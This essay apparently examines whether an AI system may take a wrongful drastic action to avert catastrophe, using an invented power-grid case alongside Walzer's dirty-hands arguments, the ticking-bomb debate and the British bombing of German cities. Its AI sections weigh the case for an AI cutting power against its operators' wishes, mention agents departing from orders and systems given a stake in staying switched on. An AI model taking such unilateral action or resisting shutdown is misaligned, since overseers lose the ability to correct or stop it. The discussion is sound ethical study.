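# Should an AI Ever Take a Wrongful Action It Believes Averts Catastrophe?

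## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers have long argued over whether a person in power may do something gravely wrong, such as killing innocent people, to prevent a disaster. Most of that argument concerns political and military leaders. Companies now let AI systems run software, send messages and control equipment, so the question also arises for machines. A large difference is that engineers decide in advance how a machine will behave in such a situation.

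Take an invented case. An AI system runs part of a regional power grid in winter. One night its forecasts point to a chain of failures that would black out the whole region for a week, and it estimates that 2,000 people would die. It finds one way to stop the chain, which is to cut off a single district within ten minutes. That district contains a hospital whose backup generators are out of service, and 20 patients there depend on machines. The system has told its operators, and they have not agreed. One of them suspects a faulty sensor. The system has the technical means to make the cut anyway. (To call it "convinced" means only that it assigns the blackout a very high probability and plans accordingly.)

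The case raises three separate questions:

1. If the forecast is correct, would cutting off the district be right?
2. Does the system have good enough grounds to rely on its forecast?
3. How should designers dispose such a system to behave when it reaches a conclusion like this?

Someone can think that the cut would be right and also that nobody should build a system that would make it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives the general reason by distinguishing a morally aligned AI, which follows rules that can reasonably be called moral, from a safe one, which does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot is immoral but safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore its insults. An AI that perfectly follows a moral theory could be very dangerous if the theory told it to sacrifice a large number of human test subjects.

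### Four moral views of the cut

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist would approve the cut if it meant 20 deaths instead of 2,000, unless some further effect outweighed the difference. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that a consequentialist may also require you to kill an innocent person yourself if that is the only way to stop other people from killing a greater number of innocent people.

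Absolutism is the view that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences of refraining. The list of forbidden acts is usually short and includes intentionally killing the innocent. If cutting off the hospital counts as such a killing, an absolutist forbids it, whether the blackout threatens 2,000 people or two million.

That "if" is harder to settle than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists several ways in which deontologists, who hold that duties bind us independently of results, narrow the ban on killing. Some apply it only to deaths that the agent intends, and the grid system's plan requires only that the district's load come off the network, not that the patients die. Others think that an agent who withdraws a protection it supplied sometimes only allows a death. The encyclopedia's example is medical staff who disconnect life support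 they had attached, when they could justifiably have given the equipment to another patient. A power supplier might try the same defence. The discussion here assumes that this defence fails and that the cut does kill the patients, since otherwise there is no wrongful act to argue about.

The usual objection to absolutism is that it forbids a wrongful act even when nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people if it goes off, and only torturing one innocent person will reveal where it is. Many philosophers think a theory that forbids the torture must be false. Kant accepted the consequence, endorsing the saying "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* sets out another absolutist reply, that the critics are absolutists too, at a more abstract level. A utilitarian permits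 no exceptions to the rule of maximising good outcomes, and it is hard to see why that rule deserves more confidence than the rule against murder.

Threshold deontology is the view that a moral prohibition holds until the harm of obeying it passes some very high level. If that level is 1,000 lives, the system may cut off the district, but if it is 5,000, the system may not. Nobody has a good account of why the line should fall at 1,000 lives and not at 900. It also seems that an agent one life short of the threshold could gain permission to kill by putting one more person in danger. A philosopher can leave the number open, but a designer who wants a machine to follow this view has to set it, whether in code or through the examples used in training.

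Dirty hands is the view that an act can be the right thing to do in the circumstances and still be a moral wrong for which the agent is guilty. On this view, someone should cut the district's power, but whoever does so wrongs 20 people. The political theorist Michael Walzer named the view in a 1973 article whose examples include a politician who orders torture to stop a bombing. He later linked it to what he called supreme emergency, a danger so close and so terrible that it may override the ban on killing the innocent.

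To many readers "right and also wrong" looks like a contradiction, and the philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks it is one. He argues that an agent who must choose between two evils should choose the lesser, and will feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Threshold deontologists also find no guilt, because they consider the act permissible once the harm at stake passes the threshold. Only defenders of dirty hands hold that the agent is guilty and owes something to the 20 patients. It is unclear what guilt would mean for software, so presumably much of this obligation falls on the people who built the system and put it in charge.

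### Judging an act and choosing a policy

Someone judging a wrongful action considers a single case, but a designer has to choose how the system will behave in every case where it becomes convinced that such an action would avert catastrophe. The system can't tell the cases where it is mistaken from the others. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes how a company makes this choice in practice. He works at the AI company Anthropic and helped write its constitution, a document that sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its AI, Claude. A company can give a model such a document as instructions, but Carlsmith thinks the more important use is in creating and grading the model's training data.

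A little arithmetic shows what the designer has to weigh. Suppose the grid system becomes convinced on *n* nights and is right on *k* of them. If it always makes the cut, 20*n* people die. If it never does, 2,000*k* people die. Always cutting costs fewer lives whenever

*k*/*n* > 20/2,000, or one night in a hundred.

A system that was wrong on 98 nights out of 100 would still lead to fewer deaths, 2,000 rather than 4,000. So the fact that AI systems make mistakes is not enough to show that they should hold back. When the harm averted is large enough compared with the harm done, even a very unreliable alarm seems worth acting on.

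But this calculation assumes a fixed number of false alarms, and the policy itself can raise that number. Anyone who wants to cut the hospital's power and knows how the system behaves can feed it false sensor readings as often as they like. The same software may also run a hundred other grids, so one flaw could cause the same mistaken power cut in many cities at once. A mistaken intervention could also kill more than 20 people. If it could kill 2,000, the system would have to be right slightly more than half the time for acting to save lives on balance.

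The research paper *SIGMA* (2026) includes an AI model specification that bases its case for caution on reversibility: "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot." This reasoning works for most decisions but not for the grid case, where a missed opportunity means 2,000 deaths that nobody can undo. A stronger point in the same specification is that drastic action often feels most justified in the situations where caution matters most. Disasters that only one AI can detect and only one terrible act can stop are presumably rarer than bad data, faulty reasoning and deliberate deception, any of which can convince an AI that it faces such a disaster.

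Consequentialists can accept this without giving up their theory. Some judge rules or character traits by their results, and judge single acts only by whether they fit the best rules. Such a consequentialist could approve rules under which the machine leaves the switch alone, and accept that people will at some point die because it followed them.

Epistemic humility means giving proper weight to the chance that one's own beliefs or reasoning are mistaken. The grid system would show it by counting the operators' doubts, and the possibility of a fault in its own forecasting, as evidence against its forecast.

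*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) gives reasons to ask this question about AI in particular. They concern Claude's situation and don't assume that it reasons worse than a person. Claude often lacks context that an employee would have, and it cannot always check a claim, take time to reflect or ask a colleague. Other people may be deceiving it to trigger a harmful intervention, and a series of plausible steps can lead it to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

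D'Alessandro also points to a limit on how far the designers can trust the system's moral judgement. They must have picked the right moral rules and trained the system to hold them, and the system must apply those rules correctly and approximate them well where it cannot apply them directly. If the designers were 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, and the conditions were independent, they could be only about 81 per cent sure of all four. The forecast could also be wrong. Humility lowers the system's confidence, but in the simple sum above the system would need to doubt itself a great deal before that confidence fell below one in a hundred. Most of the argument for restraint therefore has to come from considerations that the sum leaves out.

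### Refusing, warning and intervening

The system in the example has options besides cutting the power or standing by, and they differ in who makes the decision. An AI system's principals are the people or organisations whose instructions it is meant to follow. For the grid, these include the operators on shift, the company that employs them and perhaps the developer of the software. They may disagree, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats whose interests take precedence as partly a governance question that engineers cannot settle alone.

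Warning the principals leaves the decision with them. The system reports the forecast, shows its evidence and asks for authorisation. If the night shift hesitates, it rings the duty manager.

Conscientious refusal means openly declining to take part in something judged wrong, without acting to stop others from doing it. If the example is reversed, so that the operators order the cut and the system declines because of the patients, the operators can still throw the switch by hand. The refusal must be open, because a system that pretended to comply while quietly doing the job badly would be sabotaging its principals. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's demand that Claude be a "transparent conscientious objector", and thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people as well.

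Drastic unilateral action is a severe or irreversible step that an agent takes on its own judgement, without authorisation from those entitled to give it. Making the cut without the operators' approval is a clear case. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, and to raise concerns before a task begins, just as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through. This advice covers most trouble an AI is likely to meet, but it gives less help in the grid case, because the system has nothing to refuse. An agent can avoid doing wrong by refusing, but refusing does not prevent a disaster that will happen unless someone acts.

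Whistleblowing is an awkward middle case. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper arguing that artificial agents should be able to do it, uses a definition in which the whistleblower deliberately discloses wrongdoing to an outside body that could put it right. If the grid system had evidence that the company was hiding dangerous faults and sent it to the national regulator, it would be going around its principals and could not take the disclosure back. But people would still decide what happened to the power supply.

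Real situations also tend to offer more choices than invented ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) includes a dilemma in which an AI that runs a global climate system must decide whether to release cooling aerosols immediately to prevent deaths in a heat wave, despite early signs that they may disrupt the monsoon. The criteria for marking answers include whether the response considers a duty to inform people about the dilemma (a human-only criterion) and whether it looks beyond the yes-or-no choice to something like a partial or regional release (a model-only criterion). A grid engineer would similarly ask whether the hospital's own line can stay live or whether ambulances can bring a generator.

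Some researchers build agents that can depart from their instructions. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, do so because they worry that strict obedience can conflict with moral obligations that come up during a task. In their simulated search-and-rescue world, a user assigns a vehicle to save one victim, John. The "utilitarian" agent takes a detour to another victim whenever its score would be higher after the pickup than it is now. It gets 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death, with further deductions for time and hazards. In one example, it goes to fetch Sheila, and John's deadline passes. The agent compares scores only up to the pickup, so it doesn't count any death that the detour causes later. If it is forbidden to cross hazardous ground, it takes a different route to Sheila and still misses John's deadline.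 A "dutiful" agent, which accepts a detour only if it can still complete the assigned rescue, reaches John first and then has room for a third victim, Max. This is a toy world, and stopping to help a stranger is hardly a serious wrong, but the example shows how an agent can depart from its orders for a good reason and overlook the person it was sent to save.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its principals correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and not to work against them when they do. A corrigible grid system could refuse an order to cut power to the hospital, but it would not lock the operators out if they tried to switch it off.

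*Trustworthy Agentic AI* contrasts a corrigible system with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It describes designing agents that are corrigible and still hold to ethical limits as an unsolved problem. Researchers have studied the shutdown part of this problem in formal models where a machine chooses whether to leave its off switch working. Other designers rely on an absolute constraint, a prohibition built into an AI system that no expected benefit can outweigh. This resembles absolutism, but a designer who is not an absolutist may still want such a constraint because they think a machine that weighs every exception will get too many wrong.

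The strongest reason to build a system that would make the cut is that it would save 2,000 people when its forecast is right and its operators are wrong, while any other system would let them die. The strongest objection is that it would also make the cut on a false or planted forecast, and the people who might have caught the error could no longer stop it.

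## Walzer's politician who orders torture to stop a bombing

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who has always opposed his country's long colonial war. He and his friends win office by promising peace and decolonisation. He goes straight to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. His first decision comes when officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader. The man knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden a number of bombs in apartment buildings, and the bombs will go off within 24 hours. The politician orders the torture, although he believes that torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily during his campaign.

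Walzer keeps the case hard by allowing, in a footnote, that the prisoner may have argued against the bombings inside his own organisation. He holds that the man does not deserve torture either way.

Walzer's milder example is a candidate for office. We are to assume that good people should want him to win, but he can't win without a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver a district's votes. In return, the boss wants a say in school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate can hardly bear to discuss it. He may know that some supporters back him because they think he doesn't make such deals, or he may suspect that his own ambition makes the offer tempting. Walzer takes these scruples as signs of a good man and hopes he will overcome them.

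Primoratz (2007), in *Politics and Morality*, reports that the philosopher Andrew Alexandra doesn't share this hope. Alexandra points out that a candidate commits himself to winning only "within rational limits". He thinks no sane professional code for politicians could include a willingness to make this deal, because no politician could profess it in public or want every other politician to share it. Walzer himself later raised the threshold for such wrongdoing to something like a supreme emergency, which the ward boss's deal plainly isn't.

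### Why the order is right and still wrong

Walzer's case for giving the order rests largely on the politician's job. The politician sought a position in which other people's lives depend on what he does. If he refuses, he stays innocent, but he fails to do his duty and people die in their homes. Walzer adds that we would not want to live under leaders who consistently refused.

A utilitarian agrees with all of that and concludes that the politician did nothing wrong. Walzer considers three ways of defending this conclusion. The first is to judge each decision only on its own circumstances. Someone brought up to decide like that would have no inhibitions to overcome, which Walzer finds improbable, since we learn moral rules from other people and must explain ourselves to them when we break those rules. The second is to treat moral rules as guidelines that sum up what has worked before. A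 politician who broke one after careful thought could then feel proud of himself, but people who break serious rules rarely talk like that. They offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse, unlike a justification, admits fault. Hamlet offers both when he says "I must be cruel only to be kind", because he expects a kind result but still calls himself cruel.

The cleverest defence comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thinks guilt is useful. Things go better if most people follow the rules without weighing the consequences too finely, and someone who feels guilty about breaking a rule will break it only when disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer replies that feeling guilty depends on believing you are guilty, and a politician who accepts that his guilt is only a useful device no longer has a reason to believe this. His feeling of guilt will then tend to fade and stop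 being useful.

This is why Walzer wants a leader who knows that ordering the torture is both right and wrong. Giving the order shows that the politician is willing to do wrong when his office requires it, and acknowledging his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is morally fit to hold that office. A leader without that scruple would presumably order torture again soon, with less reason.

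Much of this argument describes how people speak and feel after they break a rule. That is some evidence that the rule still binds them, but they could be wrong, and Walzer partly concedes this when he writes "at least we feel that way".

### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus on the price

If the politician is guilty, what should happen to him? Walzer compares three answers.

Machiavelli's prince must learn "how not to be good". He may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, or lie to his people, as Numa did. Walzer thinks Machiavelli believed these acts stay bad even when they succeed, since otherwise the prince would only be learning a more roundabout way of being good. Bad acts bring the prince power and glory only if they succeed. But Machiavelli names no penalty for the wrong itself, and he doesn't say what the prince thinks of himself afterwards.

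The sociologist Max Weber described the inner life of such a politician. His statesman knows that politics works through violence, uses it anyway, and gives up his soul in doing so. He suffers for it ever after. Walzer admires this figure but also distrusts him, because a man who suffers in private decides for himself how much he should suffer. Nobody else can check whether he does, and he may be a hypocrite or enjoy the suffering. Walzer also thinks it is bad for everyone to have rulers who believe their souls are lost.

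Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian terrorists who kill and then willingly accept execution. Walzer finds the play extreme but prefers its doctrine to the other two. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. A definite penalty makes everyone look closely at the crime. Once the penalty ends, the wrongdoer can have something like clean hands again. The penalty also keeps the moral stakes high, which matters because politicians act under uncertainty and only *think* they ought to commit their crimes.

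In practice, politicians with dirty hands are seldom punished. Walzer would like society to honour such a politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad, but he can think of no authority other than priests to carry out the punishment. He ends by leaving the task to philosophy and political activity, which are weak means of enforcement.

### Whether "right and wrong" is a contradiction

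Kai Nielsen argues that the idea of dirty hands is confused, and his argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Primoratz describes his position as "weak consequentialism", the view that we can't rule out or require any kind of act without considering its consequences. Many people who aren't utilitarians hold this view. Nielsen thinks torture is normally a moral crime but isn't one when it is the lesser evil, so the politician feels guilty without being guilty.

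Walzer agrees that people can feel guilty without being guilty. For example, armies sometimes give blanks to part of a firing squad without telling the soldiers who has them. Even when the execution is rightful, a soldier may feel like a murderer, and Walzer is glad if the blanks relieve him. But suppose a soldier believes that the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding political reason. If the chance of having a blank comforts him, he can't have been serious about the prisoner's innocence, because his guilt comes from believing that he is helping to kill an innocent person, and the blanks shouldn't remove it.

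This would probably not move Nielsen, who can say that the second soldier is simply mistaken about his guilt.

The firing squad example shows that guilt can follow from a moral belief, but it can't show that the belief persists once a stronger reason overrides it.

Garrett Cullity gives a more careful version of the view that someone who breaks an outweighed duty does no wrong. As Primoratz summarises it, someone who has to break a moral rule through no fault of their own can justify the act to the people it harms, and so has not wronged them. The appropriate response is regret rather than remorse. If the agent's own misconduct created the emergency, the agent cannot justify having created it and should feel remorse. Walzer's politician opposed the war from the start, so on this view he owes the prisoner regret, and the people who began the war may owe much more.

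If the politician offered this justification to the prisoner, the prisoner might follow every step and still think the politician owes him something. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that a justified breach leaves behind a duty to make reparations, which is close to guilt but not the same. The philosopher Christina Nick complains that writers on dirty hands have concentrated on how the official should feel and treated the victims as an afterthought.

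Michael Stocker defends the idea as coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his main device as "double-counting". When the politician decides what to do, the wrongness of torture counts as a reason against it, but the lives at risk outweigh that reason. The wrongness then counts a second time, as a true description of what he did to the prisoner. This second judgement isn't a reason for him to act differently. Similarly, a man who promised to attend his sister's wedding might miss it because he is driving an injured stranger to hospital. He made the right choice, but he still broke his promise. Stocker thinks such judgements are common in moral life, both in politics and outside it.

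That seems enough to answer the charge of contradiction, because "right" refers to what the politician should do and "wrong" to what the politician did to the prisoner. But a broken promise calls for an apology, whereas Walzer says the politician is guilty of a crime. Stocker's defence is consistent with that stronger claim but doesn't prove it.

Another answer is that morality condemns the torture, but some non-moral necessity, such as a community's survival, overrides morality. According to the encyclopedia, this view could be coherent but false. Its example is an argument between Hanna Levy-Haas and a fellow prisoner in Belsen. He held that the need to survive had suspended morality in the camp, while she thought that accepting this would mean betraying her principles to save herself.

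### Punishing someone who did what was necessary

Neil Levy accepts that dirty hands exist but rejects punishment for them. *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’* (De Wijze, 2012) sets out Levy's reasons. Punishing the politician to deter others makes no sense if we would want the next leader to do the same thing. He could deserve punishment only if he were to blame, and Levy thinks we can blame people only if they could have avoided blame. The politician could not, since he would also have been at fault for letting the bombs explode. Levy would instead have society acknowledge what happened and compensate the victim. Tamar Meisels also objects to punishment, saying that if we wanted the politician to give the order, punishing him for it is "simply wrong".

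De Wijze agrees that the usual theories of punishment don't fit, and he proposes three other grounds. The first is catharsis. By repenting, apologising, making reparation and doing penance, the politician can come to terms with what he did and return to the community in good standing. The other two are recognition of the evil the victim suffered and the politician's causal responsibility for it. De Wijze also asks Levy whether the tortured man should get his freedom, a public apology, money, or all three as compensation.

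Levy and Meisels have the stronger argument if everyone knows that the torture was necessary. But usually nobody knows that when the leader gives the order, and some leaders will be wrong or lying. A leader who expects to stand trial whether or not the torture proves necessary has a reason to be very sure before ordering it. This deterrence argument is aimed at hasty or dishonest orders, though some people may die when a frightened leader hesitates over a real bomb. It is harder to say whether a court should convict a leader who turned out to be right, and catharsis seems a weak reason to send an unwilling person to prison.

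### Shue's change of mind about the ticking bomb

The best-known version of the hidden bomb comes from a 1978 essay by Henry Shue, quoted in the Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009). Unlike in the earlier nuclear example, the person to be tortured is the bomber himself, a fanatic who would rather die than talk. The device is in the heart of Paris, and there is no time to evacuate. Shue opposed torture but conceded that he could not deny it was permissible in a case exactly like this one. He also warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he withdrew the concession because he had come to think that no real case is like this one.

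Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, lists what the interrogators would have to know, and his conditions fall under four headings:

- **A real bomb.** There is one, and it is ticking.
- **The right suspect.** They have caught the right person, and he knows where it is.
- **A method that works.** Torture is likely to make him talk, he can't hold out or mislead them until the bomb explodes, and the torture won't kill him or knock him out.
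- **No alternative.** He won't talk without torture, and nobody can save the lives in another way, for example by emptying the building.

That makes eight conditions. Suppose the interrogators are 90 per cent sure of each, given that the others hold. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 per cent. If they are only 80 per cent sure of each, the chance is about 17 per cent. At that rate, they would torture roughly six people for every bombing that torture prevents, including some who know nothing and some who would have talked anyway.

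As with the power cut, long odds don't by themselves defeat the consequentialist argument. If the device would kill a million people, the expected-value calculation favors torture even at one chance in ten thousand. But people who hear the story accept only a single exception, in a case where the facts are certain. With realistic probabilities, the same calculation would license torture on thin suspicion whenever the feared disaster was large enough.

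In a later essay, Shue makes the related complaint that the story leaves out the practised torturers needed to get results within hours. A state that wants such people available has to train and keep them, and it cannot then count on using them only once. Luban adds that three supposed real examples of the ticking bomb are disputed at best and urban legends at worst. German police did threaten a suspect with torture in 2002, but they were looking for a kidnapped child. Luban also suspects that part of the story's appeal is a wish for revenge on the captive, which people mistake for a wish to save lives.

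Walzer's case is less certain than Shue's, since his prisoner only "probably" knows where the bombs are. Walzer holds that the politician is guilty even if every bomb is found. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that the politician may drop his guilt if the torture works but has committed a crime if it fails. A good result may owe a lot to luck, he argues, and doesn't change what the politician knew he was doing. But the uncertainty about what the prisoner knows does cast doubt on Walzer's other judgment, that giving the order was right.

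### Whether an AI system could have dirty hands

Walzer's politician holds an office that citizens gave him, feels remorse, and can be punished. We can test how much of this applies to an AI with the grid system from the opening example, which could cut power to a hospital with 20 patients to prevent a blackout that would kill 2,000 people.

The analogy with Walzer's politician is weakest on the question of office. Walzer stresses that both his politicians chose a position in which they might have to do terrible things, and that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid such positions. The grid system never sought its position. Several philosophers also hold that voters authorise their leaders to dirty their hands and so share the guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that even elected leaders have so broad a permission. Hiring a debt collector doesn't authorise him to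 torture the debtor, and many citizens think torture is always wrong. The grid system's operators have considered its request without agreeing to it, so it lacks even the narrow permission that a debt collector has. A parliament could pass a law letting grid software cut off a hospital in an emergency. The cut would then no longer be unilateral, and the lawmakers would share responsibility for the 20 deaths.

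Remorse is harder to judge. Walzer says that to feel guilty is to suffer, and nobody has established that software suffers. An AI system can write a moving apology because its developers trained it on human writing that includes many apologies, so the apology is weak evidence of remorse. Nielsen's distinction between feeling guilty and being guilty gives some support to defenders of machine guilt. If guilt is a fact about what an agent did, the agent may not need to feel anything. It might be enough that the system treated the ban on killing as binding, recognised that the cut would break it, and could have refrained. Sceptics will answer that a machine can represent a rule without caring about it, and that we would have no more reason to call it guilty than a faulty lift. There is a milder form of this doubt about Weber's statesman, since nobody can observe his feelings either, but humans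 are known to feel remorse.

Designers may not care who is right in this dispute. They might train a system to express guilt because systems that do so break fewer rules, which is Hare's argument applied to software. If they only want reluctance, they can train that directly. But Walzer wanted remorse to be evidence that the agent truly holds the rule it broke, and this training would not provide that evidence, because a system could learn to show remorse without being committed to the rule.

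Operators can switch a system off or retrain it, which protects people from its next mistake. Either would be a penalty of Camus's kind only if the system lost something by it. Designers could arrange that by giving the system a strong preference for staying switched on. But that preference would also give the system a reason to resist shutdown, so making it punishable in this sense works against making it corrigible.

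People can bear the penalty instead. If engineers deliberately built the system to make the cut, they weighed the 20 against the 2,000 before it did, and they resemble Walzer's politician much more than the machine does. Their company can apologise to the families, compensate them and stand trial. An engineer may still be responsible even if hundreds of people worked on the software and no one can say whose part killed the patients. In Walzer's firing squad example, a soldier who doesn't know which rifle was loaded still has whatever responsibility he took on by joining the squad.

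The comparison is weaker if nobody intended the system to act this way. Soldiers on a firing squad know that someone is about to die, while an engineer who improved the load forecasts may not have known that the system would ever cut off a hospital. The company may have been negligent, but no person in it chose to do wrong for a greater good. Only the machine compared the 20 deaths with the 2,000, which is probably the best argument that the machine itself must answer for the 20. The families would still have to seek compensation from the company.

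The encyclopedia adds a duty that applies before any emergency. Leaders who plead necessity should also work to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary, or their plea seems insincere. Walzer's politician has 24 hours, but the people who put software in charge of a power grid usually have years, and they could use some of that time to make sure the hospital's generators work.

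## The British bombing of German cities, 1940 to 1945

France surrendered to Germany in June 1940, leaving Britain without a major ally on the European mainland. Canada, Australia, India and other parts of the Commonwealth and Empire were sending men and supplies, but none could strike at Germany itself. Germany did not attack the Soviet Union until June 1941, and the United States stayed out of the war until that December. For many months British leaders had good reason to fear defeat, which would have left most of Europe under Nazi rule.

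The government responded in part by bombing German cities and deliberately killing civilians. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, judges that all the raids were crimes but that only the early ones were justified. To reach that verdict, he had to say when a leader may kill innocent people to avert a catastrophe, and philosophers have argued about his answer ever since.

### From factories to city centres

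Britain had little besides bombers to attack Germany with. Churchill said in September 1940 that "the bombers alone provide the means of victory." Arthur Harris, who led the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command from February 1942, later wrote that no other force in the West could hurt Germany. German defences shot down too many bombers in daylight raids, so crews flew mostly at night, when they had trouble finding anything smaller than a city.

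The crews thought they were doing well. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes the first reports from their debriefings as encouraging. In the summer of 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had a young economist named David Bensusan-Butt check these reports. Butt studied about 650 photographs that bombers had taken on 100 raids in June and July. These were his results for aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target:

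| Where or when they attacked | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All raids | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles is a loose standard of accuracy, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. About a third of the aircraft sent never attacked their target, so only about one in five of all those sent got within five miles of it.

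Senior officers objected that the weather had been bad and that Butt had covered only about a tenth of the flights. The figures alarmed Churchill, but he did not call off the offensive. If crews could find a city but not a factory, one solution was to bomb the city itself.

In June 1940 Bomber Command's orders required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, new orders told them simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the orders ruled out dockyards and aircraft factories as aiming points and specified "the built-up areas". That year Cherwell calculated that raids on working-class housing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. A group of scientists disputed his calculations but, as far as Walzer knows, never objected on moral grounds.

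Churchill also defended the raids as repayment for the German bombing of Britain. In a 1941 opinion poll, people who had lived through that bombing were less likely to want reprisals than people who hadn't. About three-quarters of those asked in Cumberland, Westmorland and the North Riding of Yorkshire, which German bombers had barely touched, wanted reprisals, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

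Navigation improved unevenly as the war went on. Analysts could plot 468 photographs from a 1943 raid on Berlin, and five were within three miles of the aiming point, according to the Government of Canada's official history of its air force. The raid still destroyed 2,115 houses and 13 industrial works. By the autumn of 1944, German defences had nearly collapsed in some places. Three raids on Cologne involved 2,031 flights, and Government of Canada historians found that the crews met almost no opposition. In February 1945, with the war almost won, British and American bombers burned the centre of Dresden.

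Walzer puts the German dead at about 300,000, most of them civilians, and the seriously injured at 780,000. The historian Richard Overy later estimated that all Allied bombing, including American raids, killed about 350,000 people. Walzer's figure of 100,000 deaths in Dresden is out of date. A commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died there.

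### Walzer's two tests

Walzer takes the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill and defines it as a danger that is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Imminent defeat alone doesn't qualify, because the country may only have to give up a province or make a large payment, and nobody may massacre civilians to avoid that. A horrifying danger that is still distant doesn't qualify either, because there is time to fight it by lawful means.

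Nazism was plainly horrifying enough. Walzer calls the consequences of its victory "immeasurably awful", and he thinks the danger was also close for two years after the fall of France, while Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. He asks readers to imagine themselves in Churchill's place and suppose that the chance of ever defeating Germany falls sharply unless the bombers attack cities. The leader would be committing a certain crime for a chance of preventing an immeasurable evil. Walzer thinks a leader who has studied the case closely, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives must order the attacks and accept the guilt.

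By July 1942 this argument no longer worked, and Churchill explained why. When Britain was fighting alone, he said, it planned to win by shattering Germany with bombing. Since then the Russians had done enormous damage to the German army, and American men and munitions had opened up "other possibilities". He still wanted the bombing to continue and grow. Most of the German civilians who died in the raids died after the emergency had passed, and Walzer finds no moral justification for killing them. Harris and others argued that the raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer doubts this and thinks it would not justify the raids even if true.

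Walzer calls his position the "utilitarianism of extremity" and sums it up as "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". In an ordinary war, even a just one, leaders may not trade civilians' lives for military advantage. In a supreme emergency, they may do whatever is useful and proportionate. Walzer contrasts this with a sliding scale, on which soldiers may break more rules the better their cause is, so German civilians would have weaker rights because Britain's cause was good. He holds that their rights keep their full force to the end, and that a leader who overrides them is a murderer, "though in a good cause". A threshold deontologist would disagree that such a leader is a murderer.

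Some critics complain that Walzer defends rights for most of his book and drops them when the stakes get high. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that if civilians can lose a right through other people's actions, it was only ever conditional. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that the exemption is consistent with Walzer's pluralism, which doesn't try to derive all of morality from one principle. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, suggests that Walzer could more simply have started from something close to threshold deontology, without needing to turn utilitarian in an emergency. That seems right, though it doesn't settle where to set the threshold.

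Walzer's answer became stricter over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later essay in which he says that leaders may not dirty their hands for "anything less than the ongoingness of the community". The politician in his 1973 example, who ordered torture to save people from bombs in apartment buildings, would fail this test, because the community would have survived even if the bombs might have killed hundreds of people.

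### Whose emergency counts

Walzer allows the plea to a single threatened nation as well as to a whole continent, though "not without hesitation and worry". He does not allow it to individuals, who may not kill a bystander to save themselves, and he admits he has trouble explaining the difference. He doesn't believe it is only a matter of numbers, because that would entitle large nations to do things that small ones may not.

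*Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) sets out the argument of the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who asks why only states should have this exemption. A rebel movement can also act for a political community. If rebels may plead supreme emergency, perhaps a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend may too, and perhaps a desperate individual. People find the exemption believable largely because it is rare, and each extension makes it less rare. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

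In *The supreme emergency exception*, Nathanson (2010) finds a related inconsistency in Walzer's position. Walzer condemns terrorism without exception and defines it as the random killing of civilians for a political goal, which fairly describes the early raids. He had argued that rebels in a democracy don't need terrorism and that terrorism can't succeed against a totalitarian state. But Nazi Germany was a totalitarian state, and Britain was killing German civilians to defeat it.

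Walzer later made a partial concession. Primoratz notes that when Walzer reprinted an essay on terrorism, he added that a group facing genocide might be justified in using terrorism, though no recent terrorists had been in that position. Lund defends the exemption as "tightly cabined" and says it fits the value Walzer places on political community. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, explains that Walzer values communities for the sake of their members. A community shapes its members' identities and forms a moral world for them, so its destruction is a disaster for each of them. This is a reason to treat a people differently from a corporation, but not to favour peoples with a state over those without one, so Coady's original complaint still stands.

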